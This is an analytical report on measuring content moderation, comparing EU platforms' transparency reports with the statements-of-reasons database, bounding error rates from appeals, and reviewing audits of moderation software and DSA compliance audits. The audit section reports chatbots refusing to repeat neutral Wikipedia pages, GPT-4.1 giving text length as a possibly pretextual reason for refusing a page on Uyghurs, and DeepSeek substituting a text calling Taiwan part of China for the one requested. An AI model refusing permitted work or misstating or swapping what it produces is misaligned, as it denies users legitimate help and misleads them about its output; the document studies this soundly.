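The first reports from very large services to use the template covered July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports with the 630 million statements of reasons that the same platforms had sent to the EU's public database about those six months.

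The middle columns of the table give the platforms' own figures for automated moderation. The last column, calculated from those figures, is the share of tested items that must have broken the rules if all three figures came from the same test.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
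| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1.1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

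YouTube's figures for users' content look contradictory, since its software was apparently right 99 percent of the time while catching 0.15 percent of violations. They fit together if violations were rare in the test. Let v be the share of tested items that broke a rule. The software missed (1 − recall) × v of the items and wrongly acted on recall × v × (1/precision − 1). All its mistakes are of one kind or the other, so

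1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

YouTube's figures give 0.0108 = v × 0.9987, so v is about 1.1 percent, or about 10,800 violations in a test of a million items. The software would act on about 19 items, 16 of them correctly, and miss nearly all the violations. A program that never acted would have the same accuracy to four decimal places.

Trujillo and colleagues don't know why YouTube's recall was so low. It doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube leaves up almost everything it forbids. Google says that automated systems are the first to detect the vast majority of what YouTube acts on, and that people may then review it. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that YouTube counted only removals that software made alone, so a video that software found and a person removed counted as a miss.

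TikTok's figures can't come from a random sample of what people post, because 96 percent of the items in the test were violations. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that, according to TikTok, automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6 percent of those decisions later proved accurate. These percentages match TikTok's reported recall and precision. Its "recall" therefore seems to be the share of the violations it found that software acted on without prior human review. If so, videos that nobody caught don't lower it.

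The figures for X and Pinterest also imply that their test sets were mostly violations, perhaps because the platforms tested posts that already looked suspicious. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one test, because its precision and recall would mean an accuracy of at least 0.88, higher than it reported.

Ranking platforms by recall might reward the one with the easiest test. Facebook's recall was 0.52 and TikTok's was 0.938, but few of the items in Facebook's test can have been violations. This suggests that Facebook's test was closer to ordinary posts, and therefore harder.

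Even figures from one company can be hard to reconcile. Meta reported worldwide precision of roughly 90 percent for the third quarter of 2025, but 96 and 97 percent in its EU reports. Both could be right, since the worldwide figures cover all removals and the EU figures cover only automated ones. Averages also hide short failures. Meta disclosed elsewhere that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period late that year, but the half-year figures don't show the increase.

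Few platforms gave the breakdown by language that Article 42 requires. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of its content. Figures by country are a poor substitute, because a single figure for Belgium could combine good results in French with bad ones in Dutch.

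### Comparing the reports with the database

The EU opened its database of statements of reasons in September 2023. Each entry records details of one decision, such as its date, its grounds and whether software was involved. The entry doesn't contain the post, so nobody can use the database to judge whether the decision was right, but it can show whether a platform's entries agree with its transparency reports. The European Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (March 2026) that the reports and the database now used the same categories, which would allow such checks on a large scale.

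In the table, Trujillo and colleagues compare how many times each platform enforced its own terms and conditions on its own initiative, without an outside legal notice.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
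| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |

For Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business, the totals in the reports and the database are reasonably close. TikTok reported about 90 million more actions than it entered in the database. YouTube's report has almost 180 times as many actions on users' content as the database. X has submitted statements only about illegal content since the database opened, so the nearly 21 million actions it took under its own terms are missing.

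For actions that followed legal notices, some of the gaps are in the opposite direction. Snapchat entered 1,755,538 of these actions in the database and 2,961 in its report. Trusted flaggers are expert organisations whose notices platforms must prioritise. YouTube reported 84 actions after notices from them, but the database contains one.

The two sources also disagree about the role of software. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of full automation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because almost all the decisions came on the day the content appeared. Even YouTube's advertising figures, which match closely on the number of actions, differ widely on how many involved software.

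Late entries make the database less useful for following events as they happen. Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted theirs on the day of the decision, but the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. X sent nothing on 52 of the 184 days, and Pinterest stopped submitting for 16 days in October.

Some reported figures raise doubts on their own. X labelled nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, the category for content made or altered by AI. Its report also listed more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google said privacy protections could lead it to count a person who uses several devices more than once, although these figures were for signed-in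 users.

The mismatches don't prove that a platform hid anything. A platform might, for example, count a closed account once in the database but every post from that account in its report. Separate teams, technical faults or different readings of the law could also explain the differences, and the published data can't show which of these is the cause. X's report was much more detailed and consistent than its database entries, which led Trujillo and colleagues to suspect that different teams had prepared them.

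Agreement wouldn't prove much either. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) point out that platforms write both accounts, so comparing them tests their consistency but not their accuracy. The comparison can't reveal a decision that a platform left out of both. Tessa and colleagues propose a second check, in which regulators or approved researchers would use Article 40 of the DSA to obtain the moderated content and its records, work out what the statements should have said, and compare that with the statements in the database.

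Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, especially of what counts as automated, and software that checks each report before publication. Such software could have rejected Snapchat's three accuracy figures as arithmetically impossible, but the definitions matter more because it could not have detected that TikTok was probably using "recall" to mean something else. On December 2, 2026, the European Commission discussed data quality and the inconsistencies between the two systems with platforms. The Commission's announcement, *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, says that those present committed to cooperating on more accurate data, but it sets out no new definitions.

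### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals provide some evidence about errors that doesn't depend on a sample. As with the dispute bodies' results, the success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the overall error rate. Agarwal and colleagues instead use the number of successful appeals as a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, because a platform that reverses a removal on appeal concedes that the removal was wrong.

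Some reversals aren't real concessions, because a reviewer may restore a post by mistake or as a gesture of goodwill. If these make up a share e of all reversals, the minimum becomes

F ≥ (1 − e) × R

Suppose a platform sets itself a target of no more than 3 percent wrongful removals. It then removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7 percent. The target allows 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform can have met it only if

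(1 − e) × 47,000 ≤ 30,000

which requires e to be at least 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2 percent. Unless more than a third of its reversals weren't real errors, the platform missed its target.

This works no matter how few people appeal or how unusual they are, because wrongful removals that nobody contested would only make the true total higher. If all the reversals are genuine, the 30,001st is conclusive, even if the time for appeals hasn't run out.

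The argument does depend on several assumptions:

- Every reversal must concern one of the million removals, and each removal can count only once. Dividing this month's reversals by this month's removals breaks this condition, since many of the reversals will concern older posts.
- The second reviewer must apply the same rule and the same standard to the same evidence. If the user supplies new context, or the platform restores posts whenever it is in doubt, a reversal doesn't show that the first decision was wrong.
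- The platform must have set the target before seeing the results, and it must apply to these particular removals. A long-term ambition of 3 percent could survive a bad quarter.

Agarwal and colleagues think that mismatched records will usually be the most likely explanation for an apparent breach. For example, a platform's list of restored posts might include some that it restored in bulk for other reasons. They would check for such mismatches before blaming the moderation.

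A low number of reversals, however, doesn't prove that a platform makes few errors. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's one million removals were wrong, but only 5 percent of the affected users appealed and all of them won. The platform would record 5,000 reversals, or 0.5 percent of removals, although its true error rate was 10 percent. Google Shopping's overturn rate of under 0.05 percent could come from excellent moderation or from merchants who didn't appeal. A platform can also reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals. And if it lets users contest only 2 percent of removals, it could miss a 3 percent error target without the breach showing up in its reversals, even if every appeal succeeded. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to label such cases "uninformative" instead of reporting that they found no problem.

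User reports can set a limit on recall in a similar way. Suppose that the platform also left up 140,000 posts that it later removed after users reported them, and that it accepts these as misses. Even if all one million of its removals were correct, its recall could be at most

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 140,000) = 87.7 percent

A platform with a 95 percent target would have missed it. The million must include every removal of that kind of violation, whichever team or system made it. Otherwise the calculated limit will be too low and may show a breach that didn't happen.

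Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing appeal reversals with an expert review of sampled removals tests how well a platform measures its mistakes, not how well it moderates. The platform would raise an alarm if there were more reversals than the upper end of the experts' interval for mistakes. But if moderation gets worse and the experts notice, their estimate rises too, so a platform with terrible moderation might never trigger the alarm if it measures its mistakes correctly. An alarm is still useful because it shows that the experts' interval was wrong, the records don't match or another assumption has failed.

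Agarwal and colleagues present only theory and a plan for testing it on a platform's records. They say the method would be of little use if reversals were far below the error target everywhere, but they cite a European Commission figure that suggests there are enough reversals to be worth counting. Over two years, users contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms overturned about 30 percent, or nearly 50 million. That total covers many companies and kinds of content, so we can't tell from it whether any one company missed a target.

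The larger obstacle is that EU law doesn't require platforms to set an error target that reversals could be checked against. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish one in advance, along with the numbers of removals, reversals and confirmed misses for each kind of content. Because a platform could choose a target too loose to miss, they suggest requiring it to publish the one its own staff work towards. They also note that a loose target would increase the number of areas the platform had to label uninformative. Outsiders would still have to trust that the published target was the real one, unless an independent auditor could compare it with internal documents. But even a lax target would be informative, because users would learn if a company allowed itself 10 percent wrongful removals.

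## What have outside tests of moderation systems found?

Outside tests have repeatedly found that moderation software relies too much on particular words. It often flags harmless posts that mention a minority or quote an insult, and misses hateful posts that avoid obvious terms. Researchers have good evidence of these weaknesses in individual programs, but much less evidence of how often these errors affect people on real platforms.

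### Testing without inside access

Outside researchers usually can't inspect a moderation system's training data or internal records, but they can often run a black-box audit, which means sending the system text and looking at its decisions.

The simplest outside test uses texts that people have already labelled and counts how many harmful ones the system misses and how many harmless ones it flags. Researchers can also change only one feature of a text. If "My neighbour is Christian" passes and "My neighbour is Muslim" doesn't, the religion must have made the difference. Sending the same texts every few weeks can reveal changes that the company never announced. Researchers can also analyse public records of past decisions where they exist, but they can't choose the examples.

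*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for many later tests. The researchers interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate about what moderation systems get wrong, and combined the answers with earlier research into a list of 29 kinds of case. Eighteen are hateful, and the other 11 are harmless but look similar. For example, "I hate immigrants" is paired with "I love immigrants", and a program that reacts only to the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong. A harder pair depends on negation, since a sentence saying that a group's lives "do not matter" is hateful but "No Muslim deserves to die" is not.

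The full set has 3,728 short English texts. In December 2020, Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that closes this month, flagged every direct threat. But it also flagged all but 5 of the 133 harmless sentences with a negation, and about five in six of the harmless sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Its overall accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 69 percent for a program that flagged every text. SiftNinja, a commercial competitor, flagged only 9 percent of the hateful texts.

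Sorting the results by type of case shows a developer what to fix and can also expose unequal treatment. One research classifier correctly labeled about 35 percent of the sentences when they concerned women and about 70 percent when the same sentences concerned other groups.

The texts are artificial, though. They average nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues also left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. They warn that a good result only rules out a particular weakness. A developer could train a program on sentences with the same structure and get a perfect score without improving it much on real posts.

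### Which groups the errors affect

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table shows results on two of the study's four datasets. Civil Comments contains real comments from news sites, and its hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen is partly machine-generated, and its hateful statements tend to avoid slurs. For example, one statement links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin.

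| Service | Civil Comments, false-positive rate | Civil Comments, miss rate | ToxiGen, false-positive rate | ToxiGen, miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The miss rate listed for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the texts were hateful, so the two error rates in the table would give an accuracy of about 81 percent, but the paper reports 70 percent. A miss rate of about 54 percent would match the reported accuracy.

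Perspective's 75 percent miss rate is partly due to the threshold. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.83 on ToxiGen, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful statements. Customers choose their own thresholds, and Hartmann and colleagues want the companies to give them better guidance.

The averages don't show how widely accuracy varied between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Across the datasets, the services were generally most accurate on texts about women and less accurate on those about disabled, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people.

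Such a comparison can mislead if the texts about one group are harder to classify. The team also took sentences that mentioned a minority, replaced the minority's name with the corresponding majority's, and compared the two scores. On average, a sentence scored 0.24 higher with the word "gay" than with the majority term. An increase of that size would take a post from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5, even though the post was no more hostile. Terms for Latino people usually lowered the score instead. OpenAI's service showed the least bias of this kind.

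To see what caused the errors, the researchers hid words in the misclassified texts, measured how the score changed, and read about 2,000 of the errors themselves. Many of the false positives were neutral descriptions of a group, slurs that a community had reclaimed, or replies to hate speech. Cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful statements pass moderation.

Hartmann and colleagues found that dialect accounted for 1 to 7 percent of the false positives they read, depending on the service. Because this is a share of the errors, it doesn't measure how often a service flags people who write in a dialect. In earlier work they review, features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of white Americans' English were.

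Some of the supposed errors may have been correct. The researchers judged that 10 percent of OpenAI's false positives and 13 percent of Perspective's were actually hateful, and they were unsure about another 13 percent and 11 percent, respectively. Bad labels can't explain the word-swap results, however, because those compare a service's outputs before and after the swap.

### Words whose meaning depends on the speaker

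People sometimes reclaim a slur against their own group and use it with pride or affection. The same words from someone outside the group can be abuse, so a program that sees only the text may be unable to tell the two uses apart.

For *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang tested eight language models and Perspective on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs that target Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and a majority of them judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59 percent of the posts.

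Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models' kappa scores ran from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means they agreed with the annotators no more often than chance would predict. A model that labeled half the posts as reclaimed at random would agree with the annotators 50 percent of the time. If it labeled half as reclaimed but agreed 65 percent of the time, its kappa would be (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.30. The models did best on the slur against women. On the slur against Black people, nearly every score was negative and the highest was 0.04.

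WildGuard, a guard model designed to judge requests to a chatbot, flagged every post that used a reclaimed slur. Chance and Chang had to count its "harmful" verdict as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The result is weak evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job, but it's a useful warning to platforms that might use it to moderate posts.

A more serious problem with the test is that the annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt for the models didn't include this instruction. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from asking people and models different questions. The paper also reports written explanations from OpenAI's moderation service, which normally returns only flags and scores, so it's unclear what produced them.

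A second prompt included the missing assumption and defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It improved the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened them for two other models. Chance and Chang also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because the model became more lenient. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against Black people, the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, so the new sentence worked much like a higher threshold for flagging posts.

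With 100 posts per slur, a measured accuracy near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. The results are therefore enough to show that most of these models did badly, but not to rank models with similar scores.

### When it's unclear what a system should flag

Clients may come to a counselling session to talk about suicide or violence. A moderation system that flags such talk could interrupt a conversation that is going well, while one that flags nothing could let a chatbot give dangerous advice.

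*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation systems on 258 transcripts of counselling conversations between people. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2 percent of the material, ShieldGemma 1 percent and Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, 28 percent. About 90 percent of Llama Guard's flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice, so it was mostly flagging the counselling itself.

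The researchers labelled the transcripts themselves and compared the systems' flags with their labels.

| System | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9% | 53% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 51% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma | 3% | 51% | 0% |
| The researchers' own model | 51% | 58% | 35% |

The last column, balanced accuracy, is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that a system passed. Llama Guard's recall looks better than its rivals', but it flagged harmless items almost as often as harmful ones. The researchers' own model, which they trained on mental health conversations, caught the most harmful items but flagged about a third of the harmless ones.

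These percentages probably rest on very few cases. All four recall figures are consistent with a total of 35 harmful items, of which OpenAI's service would have caught three. If so, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 3 to 22 percent. Even the top of that range is poor, but the exact ranking of the systems could easily change with another sample.

It's also hard to tell what the systems missed. Kim and colleagues say in one place that their labels mark content in OpenAI's categories, such as self-harm and violence, and in another that they mark toxic or inappropriate replies from a therapist. In their example of a flagged conversation, a client describes how she pushed her sister. If most of the missed items were like that, low recall would be good for someone using a chatbot for support, but it would be alarming if they were cruel or dangerous replies. Two of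 the researchers labelled the first 25 transcripts together, with a kappa of 0.64, and then divided the rest, so most of the labels depend on one person's judgement.

### Catching unannounced changes

A company can change its moderation at any time, so an audit's results may be out of date within weeks. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes in AI services. Every two weeks it sends GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, asks them to repeat it, and records the refusals. DeepSeek gets the pages in both English and Chinese. AI Watchman sends the same pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. Wikipedia's style is neutral, so a refusal is more likely to be caused by the topic than the wording.

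In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but about 31 percent of the pages on topics politically sensitive in China. GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent of those. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.4 percent of all pages, usually for violence. For example, it flagged a biographical text about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

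The difference between the two GPT models may have little to do with social issues. Seventy percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models had a refusal rate of a little over 1 percent. However, length may not always have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, describing it as too long and sensitive, but repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

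The researchers noticed two sudden changes, neither of which OpenAI had announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20 percent, and GPT-4.1 then reached 30 percent. These percentages are based on few pages, and GPT-5's increase came from just two.

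A language model can also answer the same request differently each time, so the team sent GPT-4.1 some of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "Abortion", one of the newly refused pages, 88 times but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. If the chance of refusal had been 88 percent all along, the abortion page would have got through two earlier runs only about 1 percent of the time (0.12 × 0.12), so GPT-4.1 had probably changed. The reruns also showed that a single attempt is unreliable, since GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal for it.

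AI Watchman tracks 52 categories in five sets of results, and a few of those 260 lines on a graph will jump by chance, which makes repeating the tests even more important. The paper describes no reruns for the pages on Israel, so that finding is weaker. The data also don't show what caused either change. Dai and colleagues suggest that a bill on abortion medication, which Texas legislators were debating that week, is a possible influence, but they call this speculation. An ordinary model update could have had the same effect.

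AI Watchman's refusal rate also leaves out subtler interference, such as a model substituting a different text for the one requested. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek at one point produced a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China".

The cost of this work limits who can do it. One run on GPT-5 cost $150 to $210. The researchers estimate that weekly runs on all the chatbots would cost $11,000 to $14,000 a year, and that repeating every query 100 times would cost 100 times as much.

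*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs fewer queries to measure how much worse a system performs for one group than for another. The auditor trains two small models to reproduce the system's answers so far, one with the largest gap between the groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the system on the texts where the two models disagree most, and repeats the process until their estimates of the gap are close. On a hate speech classifier that the team had deliberately biased, the method took an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap in AUROC to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a conventional sample balanced across groups. The saving was smaller on a commercial model that inferred people's professions from their biographies, with 340 queries compared with 1,748. The auditor still needs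 a large set of correctly labelled texts, which can cost more than the queries.

### An election in the public records

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined whether eight platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements of reasons from March to October, which the platforms had submitted to an EU database to report their moderation decisions. They compared the periods before, during and after the elections by the number of decisions and the delay between a post's publication and the decision on it.

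They found no meaningful change. Most platforms' totals grew only slightly faster in the weeks after the vote. LinkedIn was the one clear exception. On September 11, it acted on an unusually large number of comments for election-related misinformation, about 45 days after people had posted them. The platforms' own risk reports had described special election measures, such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring.

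The records don't show that those claims were false. The number of removals can stay the same while what users see changes a lot. If 1,000 posts break a rule and a platform catches 80 percent, it removes 800. It also removes 800 if violations double and it catches only 40 percent. The database has no entries for posts that a platform left up, so researchers can't use it to tell these cases apart. The database also leaves out preventive measures that don't restrict a particular post or account.

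Election posts may also be too few to noticeably affect the totals. TikTok submitted about 2.6 million statements a day. If 1 percent of them concerned the election, doubling its moderation of election posts would have raised the total by 1 percent, far less than the total normally varies from day to day.

Better labels would help, but platforms put an average of 41 percent of recent statements in a catch-all category for content outside the "scope of platform service", down only slightly from 43 percent in the database's first months. Tessa and colleagues could identify LinkedIn's action because LinkedIn had chosen the specific category for elections, but a platform that did the same work under a vaguer label would appear to have done nothing.

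An audit of these statements can show what platforms reported doing and when, but it can't measure over-blocking or under-blocking because the statements don't contain the posts.

### Languages with little training data

Most of these tests used English, which moderation software usually handles best. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the HateCheck approach to ten languages. It dropped the cases with reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. A test designed around English can therefore miss the insults, jokes and reclaimed words that matter most in other languages.

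According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the AfriHate project collected hate speech and abuse in fifteen African languages, had native speakers annotate it, and found that models' performance depended heavily on the language. The project also noted documented cases in the Global South where platforms didn't moderate at all, and others where they removed posts for containing certain words.

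A moderation system can flag harmless posts and miss harmful ones in the same language. A classifier that poorly distinguishes the two in that language will make many errors of both kinds at any useful threshold. For example, if its developers know only ten insults in the language, it will flag a journalist's post that quotes one of them and miss a post that attacks someone with an eleventh.

The problem is worse when people switch languages in the middle of a sentence or write one language in another's script, as many do. A platform could send more of these posts to human reviewers, but *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) warns that this could subject some communities to more scrutiny and longer delays than others.

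A shortage of training data isn't the only cause of moderation errors. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets in several languages and found that full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were the main source of false positives. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores. To find that half, a platform with 10 million posts a day would have to check 320,000 of them, which would take 4,000 hours a day at 45 seconds each.

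How much human moderators can reduce exposure to hate speech depends on staffing. With the number of moderators the platform reported, they could reduce it meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Plenty of Spanish text is available to train a classifier. A company could reduce the inequality by hiring more Spanish-speaking reviewers, even if its software didn't improve.

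### From a component to a platform

A platform's error rate can differ from that of the moderation service it uses, depending on how it handles the comments the service flags. Google's service flagged 58 percent of the harmless comments in one dataset. A forum that deleted everything the service flagged would lose most harmless comments like these. If reviewers checked every flag and corrected 95 percent of the mistakes, the forum would wrongly delete about 3 percent of them. An outsider who tests only the service can't tell which of these two cases a particular forum is closer to.

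*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, a tool that the streaming service Twitch uses to filter chat messages. AutoMod missed more hate speech than leading language models did, and the researchers traced its errors to poor handling of context. They had not yet tested Twitch's separate Smart Detection feature or the moderation of audio and video.

Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, allows a more complete test because it publishes a log of its moderation service's decisions. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes an audit that uses the log to assess both precision and recall. Few established platforms give outsiders enough information to do this across the whole service.

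Another limit is that none of the audits of hate speech services, reclaimed slurs, therapy sessions and social issues tested a model released in 2026. *Policy Over Purpose* appeared in November 2026 but used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer mistakes with quotations and negation, so the published percentages shouldn't be applied to them without a new test.

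Failures that recur across studies deserve more weight than any one percentage. In 2020, Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in all five commercial services, although the HateCheck tests had been public for more than three years. The two studies used different texts and methods, so a peculiarity of one dataset is unlikely to explain both results.

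Better language models can fix many of these errors, but a model can't reliably tell from a short post who wrote it. To judge a reclaimed slur, a platform may need to know whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets. Many users would object to the platform recording their race or sexuality for that purpose.

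## What do legally required audits examine, and what have they shown?

Every very large service in the EU must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it complies with the DSA. The audits published since 2024 have identified many procedural failures, such as missing notices to users. They contain much less evidence about how well moderation works, partly because auditors have often avoided the hardest questions.

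### Who hires the auditor, and what the auditor sees

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company chooses its auditor and, as Google (2025) notes in its response to its own audits, pays for the audit. Company accounts are audited in the same way, and in both cases a firm that annoys its client may lose the contract. Article 37 reduces this risk without removing it. The fee can't depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. The firm also can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed audit rules, gives moderating content for the platform and testing its moderation systems as examples of such services.

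Before the audit starts, the company must hand over a description of its internal controls, its past measurements and its benchmarks. A benchmark is the standard the company uses to judge its own compliance, such as a maximum number of hours for answering a complaint. The auditor can then interview engineers, inspect logs, read the training material that contractors give to moderators, and use the company's test systems.

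Auditors get far more access than outside researchers do. The rules suggest that auditors could reproduce a platform's accuracy figures or try to trick its systems, so an auditor could find out how TikTok calculates "recall". But while auditors must test the company's internal controls and analyse its compliance with each duty, they have to test the moderation system itself only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test is necessary.

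### One duty, from benchmark to recommendation

For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- **Positive:** the company complied.
- **Positive with comments:** the company complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmark or recommends improvements that don't affect the conclusion.
- **Negative:** the company did not comply.

If the auditor can't reach a high level of confidence either way, it gives no conclusion and explains why.

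Article 16(4) of the DSA requires platforms to send a receipt "without undue delay" to anyone who reports illegal content. According to Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the accounting firm EY, which audited Facebook in the first round, generally copied the words of the law as its criterion and added Meta's own definition of a term if there was one. To check the receipts, EY inspected a submission through Facebook's reporting system and found that Facebook had sent a receipt automatically and without undue delay.

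That finding supports a positive conclusion, which needs no recommendation. Percentages in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) imply that, of 21 platforms in the second round, 15 received a positive conclusion on this duty, four received a positive conclusion with comments and two received a negative one. Where platforms handled reports badly, for instance by sending receipts late or not at all, auditors recommended automating the notices, documenting their procedures and monitoring the results.

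A company whose overall result isn't positive has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must either carry them out or justify its refusal. Auditors sometimes comment without recommending anything. BDO, which audited X in the second round, commented on X's duty to tell users about dispute bodies. X (2025) replied that BDO had recommended no measures because BDO had acknowledged that X had a process for meeting the duty.

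EY's description of its receipt test mentions only one submission. If Facebook had failed to send 10 percent of its receipts, a single random check would have missed the problem 90 percent of the time. Thirty random checks would have missed it about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). Holznagel complains that the auditors don't seem to have run large tests, and that their reports rarely reveal how many accounts, forms or kinds of input they tried.

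### Who decides what the law means

The duty to send a receipt is clear, but many duties depend on vague words, such as "frequently" in the Article 23 rule on suspending people who post manifestly illegal content. Holznagel found in the audit report that Facebook set its threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours in the places concerned. Facebook also defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours.

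Holznagel thinks seven infringements is a surprisingly generous limit. His larger objection is that an auditor who accepts such definitions checks whether Facebook follows its own reading of the law. He found no place where EY interpreted the DSA for itself or rejected one of Meta's definitions.

EY answers that interpreting the law isn't its job. Its contract with Meta excludes opinions on legal interpretation, and its assurance report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The Commission's rules partly support EY. They tell auditors to base their criteria on information that includes the company's benchmarks, and they allow a positive conclusion with comments when a company has met a questionable benchmark. But a positive conclusion still states that the company complied with the duty itself. An auditor who believes that seven infringements is too many to satisfy Article 23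 should therefore give a negative conclusion, and Holznagel is right that auditors can't make that judgement without interpreting the law.

The benchmarks are still among the most useful things in the reports. Few people outside Meta could have known before the audits that the number was seven, and a regulator or campaign group can now argue that it should be three.

### One failure makes the whole verdict negative

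The auditor also gives an overall opinion on the company's compliance with the DSA. This opinion covers all the duties together, so a single negative conclusion makes it negative, however many positive ones there are.
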